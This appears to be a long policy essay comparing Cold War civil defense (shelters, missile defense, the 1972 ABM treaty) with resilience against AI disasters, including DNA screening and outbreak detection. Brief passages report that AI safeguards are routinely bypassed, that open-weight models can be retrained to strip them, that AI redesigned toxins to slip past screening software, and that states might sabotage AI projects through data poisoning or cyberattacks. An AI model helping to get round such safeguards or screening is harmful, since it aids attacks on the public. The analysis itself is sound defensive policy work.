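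Britain's booklet *Protect and Survive* met a similar reception. The Home Office had prepared it in the mid-1970s to accompany television and radio broadcasts in the last days before a war. After *The Times* drew attention to it in January 1980, the government put it on sale that May for 50 pence. The booklet told people to stay at home, build a refuge from doors and bags of earth, store food and water for 14 days, and label and cover their dead. Without a crisis to explain it, the advice looked both sinister and ridiculous. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament sold copies itself, expecting readers to lose faith in the policy. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. In 1982 the government called off a national exercise because so many local councils refused to join.

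### What the skeptics got right

The skeptics were right to reject the survival rates that shelter advocates advertised. In 1961 *Life* magazine said that 94% of Americans could survive an attack if everyone had a shelter, and the chemist Willard Libby said 90% to 95%. That autumn, *Time* published an estimate that fallout shelters would reduce deaths from 160 million to 85 million, leaving barely half the population alive. The military writer Hanson Baldwin called the 90% claim "utter hokum", according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On* (2011). Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, pointed out that bombs exploded high in the air would produce little fallout but extensive fires. Later government studies supported both men's criticisms in the case of attacks on cities.

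British skeptics were right about the booklet's instruction to stay at home. In 1981 a senior Home Office scientist compared staying at home with scattering into the countryside under three kinds of attack, and more people survived by scattering in all three. In an attack aimed mainly at civilians, about 12 million more people would have died if the public had stayed at home.

People who concluded that nothing would help were wrong. One man in Omaha said, "We're all going to be dead in the first five minutes anyway", but in most of the attacks that analysts studied, tens of millions of people would have lived longer than that. Many people also misunderstood radiation. In the eight cities, only 43% knew that most fallout quickly loses its power to harm, and 69% thought a shelter needed an airtight door, when thick walls are what stop most of the radiation from fallout. American Heritage repeats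 the mistake about airtightness, claiming that one hole was fatal.

The public may have understood one question better than the officials who tested them. In the survey, 39% of respondents agreed that a nuclear war would destroy the food supply and soon kill even people in shelters, an answer that was scored as wrong. Later research on smoke and crop failure has made that answer look much more reasonable.

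### Advice to every household in Sweden and Finland

In late 2024 Sweden's civil defense agency began sending a new edition of its brochure *In Case of Crisis or War* to more than five million households. It asks people to prepare to manage for a week without outside help. Finland published a similar guide online that November, and its authorities have long recommended keeping supplies for at least three days. Neither country's advice has been ridiculed anything like as much as *Protect and Survive* was.

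Finns and Swedes trust their governments only modestly more than the OECD average, though high trust is the usual explanation for their participation in civil defense. In an OECD survey in late 2023, 47% of Finns and 43% of Swedes had high or moderately high trust in their national government, compared with an average of 39% across member countries. The Americans who declined to build shelters in 1961 appear to have trusted their government much more, though the survey question was different.

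How much governments ask of people probably matters more. Sweden and Finland ask households to keep food, water, warm clothes and a radio, which are also useful in a winter power cut, and leave building shelters to the owners of large buildings. This resembles what Americans were willing to do in the 1960s, when three times as many families stored food as altered their homes. People also read the Nordic advice in peacetime, as its writers intended, when they can ask questions about it or try it out.

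Household readiness is still uneven. Most Finnish households say they could manage for three days, but drinking water is often in short supply. In Sweden, far more people have some supplies than have enough for a full week. These findings are self-reported, and the American shelter surveys suggest that such reports should be treated with caution.

### Public opinion and personal preparation for AI disasters

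Americans' views on AI resemble their views on public shelters in 1963, in that many are worried and most want the government to act. In a mid-2025 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much, and that 62% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively.

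Confidence is lower than it was in the early 1960s, so a government that asks for cooperation in an AI emergency may meet distrust from the start, as it did in the 1980s. The high support for rules calls for the same caution as the shelter polls, because none of these questions measures how people rank AI against their other concerns or what they would do themselves.

Some people are already giving advice to individuals. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a forum post, concedes that no private preparation would help if AI systems set out to kill everyone, and that none is needed if life continues as normal. It recommends preparing for disasters in between, such as an AI-enabled pandemic or a cyberattack on essential services:

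- a reusable respirator with spare filters, for about £20 to £40
- unique passwords, two-factor authentication, backups, and an agreed way for relatives to check that an urgent message is genuine
- food, water, medicine and other essentials for one or two weeks

Norman suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on all this. If the goods cost $400 and the week is worth $1,500, the effort breaks even at about a 1-in-5,000 chance of saving one life, valued as before at $10 million. Most of the cost is time, so a shorter list would be easier to justify. Backups and stored water are also useful after ordinary thefts and storms, and none of the advice depends on believing a particular forecast about AI. This makes it more credible than a promise that 94% of the country will survive.

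Household preparation still depends on things a household can't provide for itself. A respirator protects people only if it fits and they put it on before exposure, so a health service has to detect the outbreak and warn them in time. Nurses, drivers and power workers have to keep working, because if they stayed at home with their own supplies, everyone else's two weeks of supplies would run out and not be replaced.

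## The argument that protection makes disaster more likely

Most Americans who decided against a shelter doubted that it would save them. Some strategists worried instead that effective protection could make nuclear war more likely.

One version of this argument is that protection provokes rivals. A country that can strike first and survive the retaliation is more dangerous than one that can't, so a rival that sees its enemy building protection may add weapons or, in a crisis, attack before the protection is ready. The other version is that the protected country's own leaders may take more risks because they expect to lose less. The two claims need separate evidence because either effect can occur without the other.

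### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

Suppose war has a 2% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, of whom shelters would save 10 million. If building the shelters doesn't change the chance of war, they reduce expected deaths from 2 million to 1.8 million. If it raises the chance by more than about 0.22 percentage points, expected deaths increase.

More generally, protection that prevents a share s of the deaths does net harm if it raises the chance of war by a proportion greater than s / (1 − s).

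| Share of deaths prevented | Rise in the chance of war that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Nobody can tell a 2% chance of war from a 2.2% chance, so estimates of probability could never have settled the dispute over modest shelter programs. A very effective defense could raise the chance of war by much more and still save lives on balance, but it also gives a rival the most reason to react. If the rival builds enough weapons to kill as many people as before, the defense no longer reduces deaths in a war, and any increase in the chance of war leaves people less safe.

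### Assured destruction, damage limitation and the price of a reply

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, built nuclear policy around assured destruction, the ability to devastate an attacker after a first strike. In *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum he sent to President Johnson in December 1964, he suggested that the ability to kill 25% of the Soviet population (55 million people) and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry should be enough to deter an attack.

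Damage limitation means reducing the harm one's own country would suffer in a nuclear war. Its methods include shelters, defenses against missiles and bombers, and destroying the enemy's missiles before launch. That last method makes a full damage-limiting program hard to tell from preparation for a first strike.

If both sides rely on assured destruction, then when one side limits the damage it would suffer, it weakens the other's deterrent, which the other can restore by buying more weapons. The cost-exchange ratio is how many dollars a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. At a ratio of 3, an attacker can offset $3 billion of defenses with $1 billion of missiles. At a ratio below 1, the defender can keep up while spending less than the attacker.

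### Why fallout shelters scored better than missile defense

Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, worked for the Pentagon's research director. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), describes how he refused to join a Pentagon group on nuclear strategy because it had 18 topics and no method. The director told him to do the study himself.

The Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (January 1964) compared ways of limiting damage by how much each dollar would save. It assumed a population of 210 million in 1970, Soviet missiles of five megatons each, and a further 5,000 megatons on military targets. The last column of the table is based on the study's cost of $25 million per working Soviet missile.

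| Program | Total cost | Survivors of 400 missiles | Missiles needed to kill half the population | Cost-exchange ratio of the added spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | 100 | – |
| Fallout shelters for all | $5.8 billion | 52% | 450 | 0.7 |
| Also defend 15 target areas | $15.1 billion | 58% | 620 | 2.2 |
| Also defend 30 target areas | $23.2 billion | 62% | 770 | 2.2 |
| Also defend 60 target areas | $35.9 billion | 66% | 830 | 8.5 |

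Against 400 missiles, the shelters would have saved about 46 million people for roughly $125 each. A Department of Defense chart from the previous November had shown a similar gain, from 60 million survivors to 110 million in a mid-sized attack. The Soviet Union would have needed 350 more missiles to kill half the population anyway, and these would have cost $8.75 billion, more than the shelters. The first $9.3 billion of missile and bomber defenses would have forced it to buy only 170 more missiles, for $4.25 billion. The bottom row is probably too harsh on the missile defenses, because Kent designed them for an attack of 400 missiles.

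Shelters did better than missile defenses because an attacker can't easily get around them. They work wherever fallout lands. Missile defenses protect particular cities, and Kent assumed that Soviet planners would know which ones and hit the others first. In *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X*, McNamara pointed out to Johnson in late 1966 that attackers could also explode bombs on the ground upwind of a defended city and let the fallout drift over it.

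Decoys are another cheap way to counter missile defense, though they don't work against basement shelters. In 1991 Kent calculated that 200 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success, would save 14% of the value of the targets in an attack by 1,000 warheads. If the attacker replaced 20 of the warheads with 400 lightweight balloons, the defense would save only 11%.

Fallout shelters don't protect factories, however. Beyond the first $5.8 billion, missile defenses saved about as many lives per dollar as blast shelters did, and they also protected industry, so Kent ranked them next. The Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), a larger version of the study completed that September, kept this order and lowered the estimated cost of the fallout shelters to $5.2 billion. Its analysts also doubted that 90% of people would get into blast shelters,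 though the January study had assumed that 90% would get into fallout shelters. If fallout shelters had saved only half as many people as Kent expected, they would still have cost about $250 per life. Even General Earle Wheeler, who wanted money to prepare for producing missile defenses without delay, agreed in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that nationwide fallout shelters offered a high return.

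Keeping 70% of Americans alive would have cost $28 billion by the September figures. About $6 billion of this was for missiles to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Kent wanted one warhead for every silo, and thought this worthwhile even if four-fifths of the silos were empty by the time the warheads arrived. Such weapons work best if they arrive before the enemy has fired, so a Soviet planner could reasonably have seen the whole package as preparation for a first strike.

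The published cost-exchange ratios were 0.8 for keeping 70% of the population alive and 1.7 for keeping 90% alive. According to Kent's memoir, the charts he showed McNamara had worse ratios, about 2 and 6, because the official exchange rate had made Soviet missiles look too expensive. That explanation is puzzling, since the analysts wrote in the September study that they had used American manufacturers' prices for Soviet weapons. In both versions, the ratio is worse for the higher survival goal. McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose a race between its defenses and Soviet missiles, and should try to avoid one by negotiating a treaty against nationwide defenses. He also observed that even if 70% survived, critics would point to 60 million dead.

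### McNamara's estimates of a Soviet reply

By late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptor missiles. McNamara compared a version that would defend 25 cities for at least $10.5 billion with one that would defend 50 for at least $20 billion. Both packages included more fallout shelters and better bomber defenses.

| American deaths in a war in 1976 | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
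|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 100 million | 80 million |
| 25 cities, no Soviet reply | 15 million | 15 million |
| 50 cities, no Soviet reply | 10 million | 5 million |
| 25 cities, after Soviet reply | 90 million | 75 million |
| 50 cities, after Soviet reply | 75 million | 70 million |

The assumed Soviet reply was 200 mobile missiles against the smaller system and 650 against the larger. In *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, another memorandum from 1966, McNamara estimated that these missiles would cost about $10 billion and $20 billion respectively over ten years. On those figures, the Soviet Union could afford the reply but would have to spend roughly as much as the United States.

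The cost to the Soviet Union of offsetting Nike-X depended on how many Americans it thought it had to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough, it would have to spend one dollar for every four the United States spent. If it wanted to be able to kill 55 million, about 25% of the American population and so in line with McNamara's own standard, it would have to spend $1.25 for every American dollar. McNamara estimated that American costs would probably overrun by 50% to 100%. If the comparison left this out, the true ratio would have favored the attacker in this case too. But the case against Nike-X rested mainly on his belief that Soviet leaders would spend whatever it took to offset the system, a reaction he called a "virtual certainty".

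McNamara also wrote that the system would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". That is hard to accept, because his own table shows 25 million fewer deaths with the larger system if the Soviet Union strikes first, even after it has responded to the system's deployment. By the earlier formula, the chance of war would have had to rise by a third to cancel that benefit. He had better reason to doubt that the interceptors would work as well as the calculations assumed.

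The estimate of 5 million American deaths if the United States struck first probably alarmed Moscow most. A president who expected to lose 5 million people instead of 80 million might be tempted to attack, or a Soviet general might think the president was tempted.

Fallout shelters on their own created much less of this problem. In Kent's calculations, 400 missiles would still have killed 48% of a fully sheltered population and destroyed 63% of industry. That is nearly twice the deaths McNamara thought necessary for deterrence and almost enough industrial damage, so the Soviet Union would have had little reason to buy more missiles. (The margin would have been thinner if an American first strike had already destroyed most Soviet missiles.) McNamara therefore rejected Nike-X as a defense against a Soviet attack but continued to support shelters. He estimated that including them in new buildings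 would add 50 million places for $800 million and save another 3% to 4% of the population. Spending a further $1 billion on single-purpose shelters would save less than 1%. Congress had already refused him $10 million for a trial.

### The treaty of 1972

McNamara proposed negotiations on limiting missile defenses in the same 1966 memorandum. When he and Johnson proposed this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it and said that defending one's country was moral. In September McNamara explained his reasoning in a speech in San Francisco and announced a light missile defense against China. His reasoning applied less to China, which was poor and had few weapons, so it could not cheaply offset the defense. McNamara estimated that a system costing about $4 billion would cut American deaths in an attack by 75 Chinese missiles from 10 million to 1 million.

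The Soviet government changed its mind over the next few years, perhaps partly because it doubted that it could keep up with American technology. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defenses but did not limit shelters. It allowed each country two missile defense sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a later protocol reduced the limit to one site. According to the treaty's preamble, limiting missile defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely.

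The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, but both countries added thousands of warheads in the decade after signing it. They might have added even more if each had faced a growing missile defense, though nobody can check that.

### How rivals reacted in practice

Kennedy had defended shelters as insurance against wars that deterrence could not prevent, such as accidental ones. This is a good reply for accidents. In the example with a 2% chance of war, suppose half the risk comes from accidents that shelters don't affect. The chance of a deliberate war would have to rise by more than a fifth, from 1% to 1.22%, to cancel the shelters' benefit. The insurance argument is weaker for miscalculation, because a frightened rival might misread the shelters themselves.

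The physicist Eugene Wigner, who led civil defense research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1960s, disagreed that shelters were provocative. He argued that they can't be used to attack anyone, and that the Soviet Union was building its own without expecting anyone to take offense. He was more worried about blackmail. If the Soviet Union could empty its cities in a crisis and the United States could not, Soviet leaders could make threats that an American president would find hard to resist.

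Wigner was right that shelters are harmless in themselves, but they matter more when the country that has them can also attack. Switzerland eventually had a shelter place for everyone, and no neighbor seems to have felt threatened. But Switzerland had no nuclear weapons, so its example shows only that people don't find shelters alarming on their own. It doesn't show how people would see shelters in a country with thousands of warheads.

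The records of the nuclear powers are more informative because they contain clear reactions to missile defense. The United States sped up a new submarine missile and planned to put three separately aimed warheads on many of its land-based missiles, as a hedge against a large Soviet defense system and more accurate Soviet missiles. It also spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on decoys and similar devices. Part of this was a response to a Soviet network known as Tallinn. The Joint Chiefs cited it as a possible missile defense, but intelligence analysts eventually decided that it was weak and no major threat, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Britain later spent about £1 billion on decoys and tougher warheads so that its few missiles could get past the defenses around Moscow. But missile defenses can't have been the only reason for multiple warheads, because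 the United States kept adding warheads after the 1972 treaty had removed most of the threat.

The Soviet side is less well documented. In 1966 Johnson's science adviser warned that Soviet leaders felt "under the gun". After President Reagan announced a plan in 1983 for missile defenses in space, Soviet officials considered a long list of responses. Working from the papers of a Communist Party official, the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig found that they eventually decided fairly simple countermeasures would be enough.

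Reactions to shelters were milder. In the 1970s Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, argued that Soviet shelters and evacuation plans might let Moscow come out ahead in a nuclear war. Such warnings helped persuade the Carter administration to back crisis relocation, a plan to evacuate cities if war seemed likely. The Soviet program did therefore provoke a response, but that response was an inexpensive imitation, not an attack or a large purchase of missiles.

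The United States could also have aimed its reserve weapons at the evacuees, which would have cost almost nothing. If an attacker were certain to do this, evacuation would have a terrible cost-exchange ratio. The possibility weakened the case for evacuation, but the attacker would have to want to kill civilians for its own sake, and the 1978 interagency study had found that evacuation would still leave more people alive.

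Using shelters is probably more provocative than building them. In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, sent its London office a list of possible signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The list, which the defector Oleg Gordievsky later published, included civil defense shelters, evacuation routes and blood donation drives. An enemy learns nothing new from a shelter that has stood under an apartment block for 20 years, but emptying a city overnight looks like the start of a war. A government that relies on evacuation therefore has to choose between evacuating early enough to save people and avoiding that impression.

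### Do protected leaders take more risks?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one feels better protected. Most of the evidence comes from everyday life. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which offset the lives saved. Later research has mostly found a smaller effect or none. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, reported in 2003 that seat belts saved lives and that people who wore them did not drive noticeably worse.

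Drivers' behavior is a poor guide to that of presidents, who face a nuclear crisis once or twice in a career, if ever. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked Steuart Pittman, the head of civil defense, what could be done for people within range of the missiles if he invaded Cuba. Pittman had little to offer. Kennedy did not invade, but he had many other reasons not to. The exchange does show that a leader considering force may ask how well the public is protected.

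In 1978 the CIA judged that Soviet leaders could not be confident in their civil defenses, and that those defenses would not embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. This was an opinion, but the casualty estimates make it plausible. A leader who expects 90 million deaths instead of 100 million has hardly any more reason to take that risk. Leaders also had their own deep bunkers, so public shelters made little difference to their safety.

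Protection is more likely to make a government willing to start a war when the protection is very good and the expected attack is limited. Israel began the war of June 2025 knowing that Iran would fire missiles in return. Its interceptors and safe rooms probably made the decision to attack easier, although nobody can say whether Israel would have held back without them. Protection can also have the opposite effect, because a government that loses few people to rockets is under less pressure to respond with an invasion.

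The evidence for risk compensation among leaders is weak for partial measures such as fallout shelters. It is stronger, though still circumstantial, for defenses intended to stop nearly everything.

### Deterring an AI project by threatening to sabotage it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that seemed about to build such a system would threaten its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

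Sabotage would begin covertly, with spies finding out what a project was doing and insiders or hackers tampering with the training data or the model so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. It could then bomb the building and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI.

If peace depends on this threat, a fortified data center is the equivalent of a missile defense. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortification is impractical as well as unwise. Building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Rivals would also have years to act before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states formally agree not to fortify, because even a rumor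 of fortification could cause a crisis. They also recommend building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

The proposal needs a level of security that may be hard to achieve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the technology, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. A weakness that lets in one country's hackers may let in others. States would also need clear red lines that others could monitor, and the will to act when someone crossed one. Attacking data centers would be a dramatic escalation, since most past sabotage of this kind happened in wartime.

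*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) It favors deterrence over a race because deterrence slows both sides down. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, a state that wanted to stop one would have only missiles left, and might risk nuclear war by using them. Developers may also learn to train advanced systems with less computing power or across many sites, which would leave no large data center to threaten.

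The comparison with nuclear deterrence has another weakness. During the Cold War, cities were vulnerable but the weapons for retaliation mostly were not, so either side could wait until it was attacked and then retaliate. A saboteur can't wait, because the threat is worthless once the rival's AI is finished. A government that fears it is running out of time may act on evidence as poor as the early reports about Tallinn. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that a state whose data center is wrecked still has its nuclear weapons, so the saboteur has good reason to keep the attack small. That makes a large war less likely, but it doesn't show whether a small attack would work.

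Hendrycks and colleagues' advice against fortification is more persuasive for buried data centers than for computer security, which they themselves want much more of. Burying a site mainly protects it from a government with missiles, and it reveals to that government that something important is inside. Computer security also keeps out thieves who might use a stolen model for a biological attack or cyberattack.

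### Would resilience give AI developers an excuse to race?

Risk compensation would work differently with AI. A president who gambles on nuclear war puts his own country at risk, whereas an AI company decides how fast to go while the public bears most of the harm. Even if the company feels no safer itself, it can take more risks once regulators and voters worry less, for example by arguing that better vaccines make it acceptable to release a model it would otherwise have held back. If the vaccines halve the deaths from each attack but the release doubles the number of attacks, the total number of deaths stays the same.

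AI companies have not needed protection as an excuse to race. They have competed hard for years with few defenses in place, much as the superpowers kept building missiles while most of their citizens had no shelter. Neglecting resilience is therefore unlikely to slow anyone down, and it would leave people exposed if the race continued.

A narrower, more realistic worry is that a company or a minister may take credit for protection that doesn't exist yet, such as a vaccine factory still under construction. Regulators could guard against this by refusing to relax a safeguard until somebody has tested the defense meant to replace it. They should also ask how much of the harm the defense would prevent, because a measure that stops 10% of deaths justifies very little additional risk.

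### Defenses that protect rivals too

Protective measures give a rival the least to fear when the rival benefits from them too. If one country detects a new disease early, every other country gets more time to prepare. When programmers fix a flaw in widely used software and publish the fix, users in rival countries can install it too. Neither measure helps anyone build a dangerous AI system or get away with an attack. A useful test is whether a government would welcome its rival adopting the same measure. The United States should be glad to see China improve its disease surveillance, but it would not welcome a secret Chinese data center under a mountain.

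Some defenses are harder to classify. A power grid that can withstand cyberattack keeps hospitals running, but it also lets a government launch cyberattacks with less fear of retaliation. An AI system that finds software flaws protects everyone if its owner reports them, but gives one side an advantage if its owner keeps them secret. How a government uses and shares such defenses matters at least as much as the technology. Publishing what a system is for, or letting outsiders inspect it, costs far less than the missiles that the United States bought partly because it mistook the Soviet air defenses near Tallinn for a missile defense.

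## Defenses against AI-assisted biological attack

Governments, foundations and AI companies have promised large sums for AI resilience since 2025 but have paid out little of the money. The largest pledge is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation made the pledge in October 2025 and promised another round of funding the following March. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the $25 billion. When Zaremba described the foundation's plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*, more than $130 million in resilience grants was nearly final. That is about half a percent of the pledge, and the grants also have to cover cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

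| Funder | Promised | Awarded or nearly final |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, including health research; over $1 billion of spending expected within a year | $40.5 million in general grants; over $130 million for AI resilience |
| British government | £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, over an unstated period | None announced |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million for the same lab, in computing credits, model access and technical support | None announced |

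The British lab is supposed to find new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It had no director, site or start date when the government announced it in October 2026, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). The companies set the price of the credits they are giving, so their £200 million gift will probably cost them less than that.

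### How much AI helps an attacker

A language model can explain published research, help plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed, all of which used to take an experienced colleague. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, found that the leading models now outscore every expert it has tested in that expert's own field. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that people can consistently get around the safeguards on such models.

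Written tests are weaker evidence of what a beginner could do in a laboratory. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted virology tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is consistent with AI giving no help or a good deal of it. Today's models are also much stronger than those tested. A $3.4 million grant described in UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* will fund research on how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability.

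AI companies' own safeguards can't be the only defense, because anyone can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists usually order DNA online from companies that build it to a given sequence. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and has a specialist look at any match. At least two nonprofits offer free screening software, so the main cost is the specialists' time.

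Screening began as a voluntary practice. Researchers built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private groups developed screening software a few years later, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American nonprofit.)

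The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the laboratory. New machines must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorized. Machines already in use are exempt, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this gap, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Gronvall also observed that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without synthesizing it from scratch.

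The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, and a later president could revise it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to write the standards and test the software, but will do so only if it has the money. A law could close the gap in coverage and make the rule harder to drop, much as building codes protected the Finnish shelter program. Such a law has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did leaders of American companies that make DNA. A Senate bill described by AEI, a Washington think tank, would require every company that sells to American customers to screen orders and undergo audits and adversarial tests. Congress has not passed it or the related House bill, and both will lapse when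 the new Congress meets in January.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt the rules in an American law to keep access to the American market. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this reason to adopt them.

Tests have found serious weaknesses in screening. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them. Once updated, the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. This suggests that screening software can improve quickly, which is encouraging, but someone who tries repeatedly could still get past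 it.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds such work. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, someone who tried five suppliers at random would have about a 41% chance of finding one that let the order through (1 − 0.9⁵). But the first supplier would refuse nine times out of ten, and if refusals are reported to the police, as the new policy intends for flagged orders, few people would get a fifth try.

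Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers screen poorly. That is sensible, but withholding test results makes it harder for legislators to know whether screening works. NIST could publish the overall failure rate and share each supplier's results only with that supplier.

### Finding an outbreak early

Metagenomic sequencing could in principle find a pathogen that nobody knew to test for, whereas an ordinary test detects only a particular virus. The sequencer reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater or pooled nasal swabs. Software then searches for sequences that are spreading quickly or show signs of engineering.

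Much of the value of a detection system depends on its speed. Suppose infections double every three days and a laboratory collects the first informative sample when 10,000 people have caught the disease. About 254,000 people will have been infected by the time the result arrives if it takes 14 days, compared with 20,000 if it takes three. SecureBio's detection team now needs 14 days and has received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation to reduce that to three within a year. (A separate team at SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models, and the grant can't fund it.) Most of the time saved would come from faster transport, automated preparation and better use of computers. The grant will also pay to expand nasal sampling to three more cities.

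SecureBio considers the basic method proven but has not yet checked whether it misses any class of virus. Its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because the consumables are expensive. A system that could protect a whole country would cost much more, and the project is meant in part to find out how much.

Wastewater testing has already prompted action against a known virus. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. No one is known to have been paralyzed. But officials knew what polio was and had a vaccine ready. If they found an unfamiliar sequence in a few samples, their position would be closer to that of officials in 1976, so they should agree beforehand on which findings would trigger further sampling, a public warning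 or the release of respirators.

An attacker could reduce the warning time by releasing a pathogen in many places at once, or in countries without monitoring. The benefit of early detection also depends on what people can do with the extra 11 days.

### Respirators for essential workers

A reusable respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. American workplace rules give the half-face type an assigned protection factor of 10, meaning that a trained wearer with a good fit should inhale no more than a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air. Fallout shelters have a similar protection factor for radiation. Disposable N95 masks have the same rating as half-face respirators, but they wear out quickly and can run short, as they did during the pandemic.

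Reusable respirators for 20 million nurses, drivers, power workers and others would cost a government $800 million, at $40 each. At the earlier value of $10 million per life, the purchase would break even if it saved 80 lives in expectation. If the equipment lasted ten years, it would cost $80 million a year, compared with $700 million a year for keeping 3.5 billion disposable masks fresh. Both the number of workers and the ten years are assumptions, and the filters might need replacing sooner. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists affordable protection for such workers among the work the foundation funds.

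Hospitals have shown that staff will use reusable masks. In 2020 the Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh moved most of its staff from disposable masks to reusable ones within about a month, and estimated that the new system cost at most a tenth as much per month.

The evidence that better masks prevent infection is less clear. In 2022 Loeb and colleagues reported on a trial with about 1,000 health workers, in which 9.3% of those told to wear N95s caught COVID-19, compared with 10.5% of those told to wear surgical masks. The difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier American trial of N95s against influenza found no advantage either. The workers wore the masks only for part of the day and could catch the virus at home, and neither trial used reusable respirators. Workers would probably wear their masks more carefully if they expected a disease to be deadly. Still, a government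 should plan on much less than tenfold protection in practice.

Respirators don't protect against diseases that spread through food, insects or touch. Respirators stored in a central warehouse might also reach bus drivers only after they have stopped coming to work, so it makes more sense to hand them out in advance, test their fit, and check occasionally that people still have them.

### Cleaner indoor air

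Many respiratory infections spread through shared indoor air. In a well-mixed room, the steady concentration of virus is the rate at which infected people breathe it out divided by the flow of clean air. Filtering the air, bringing in more from outside and killing the virus with ultraviolet light all effectively increase that flow. Raising it from the equivalent of two air changes an hour to twelve cuts the concentration to a sixth.

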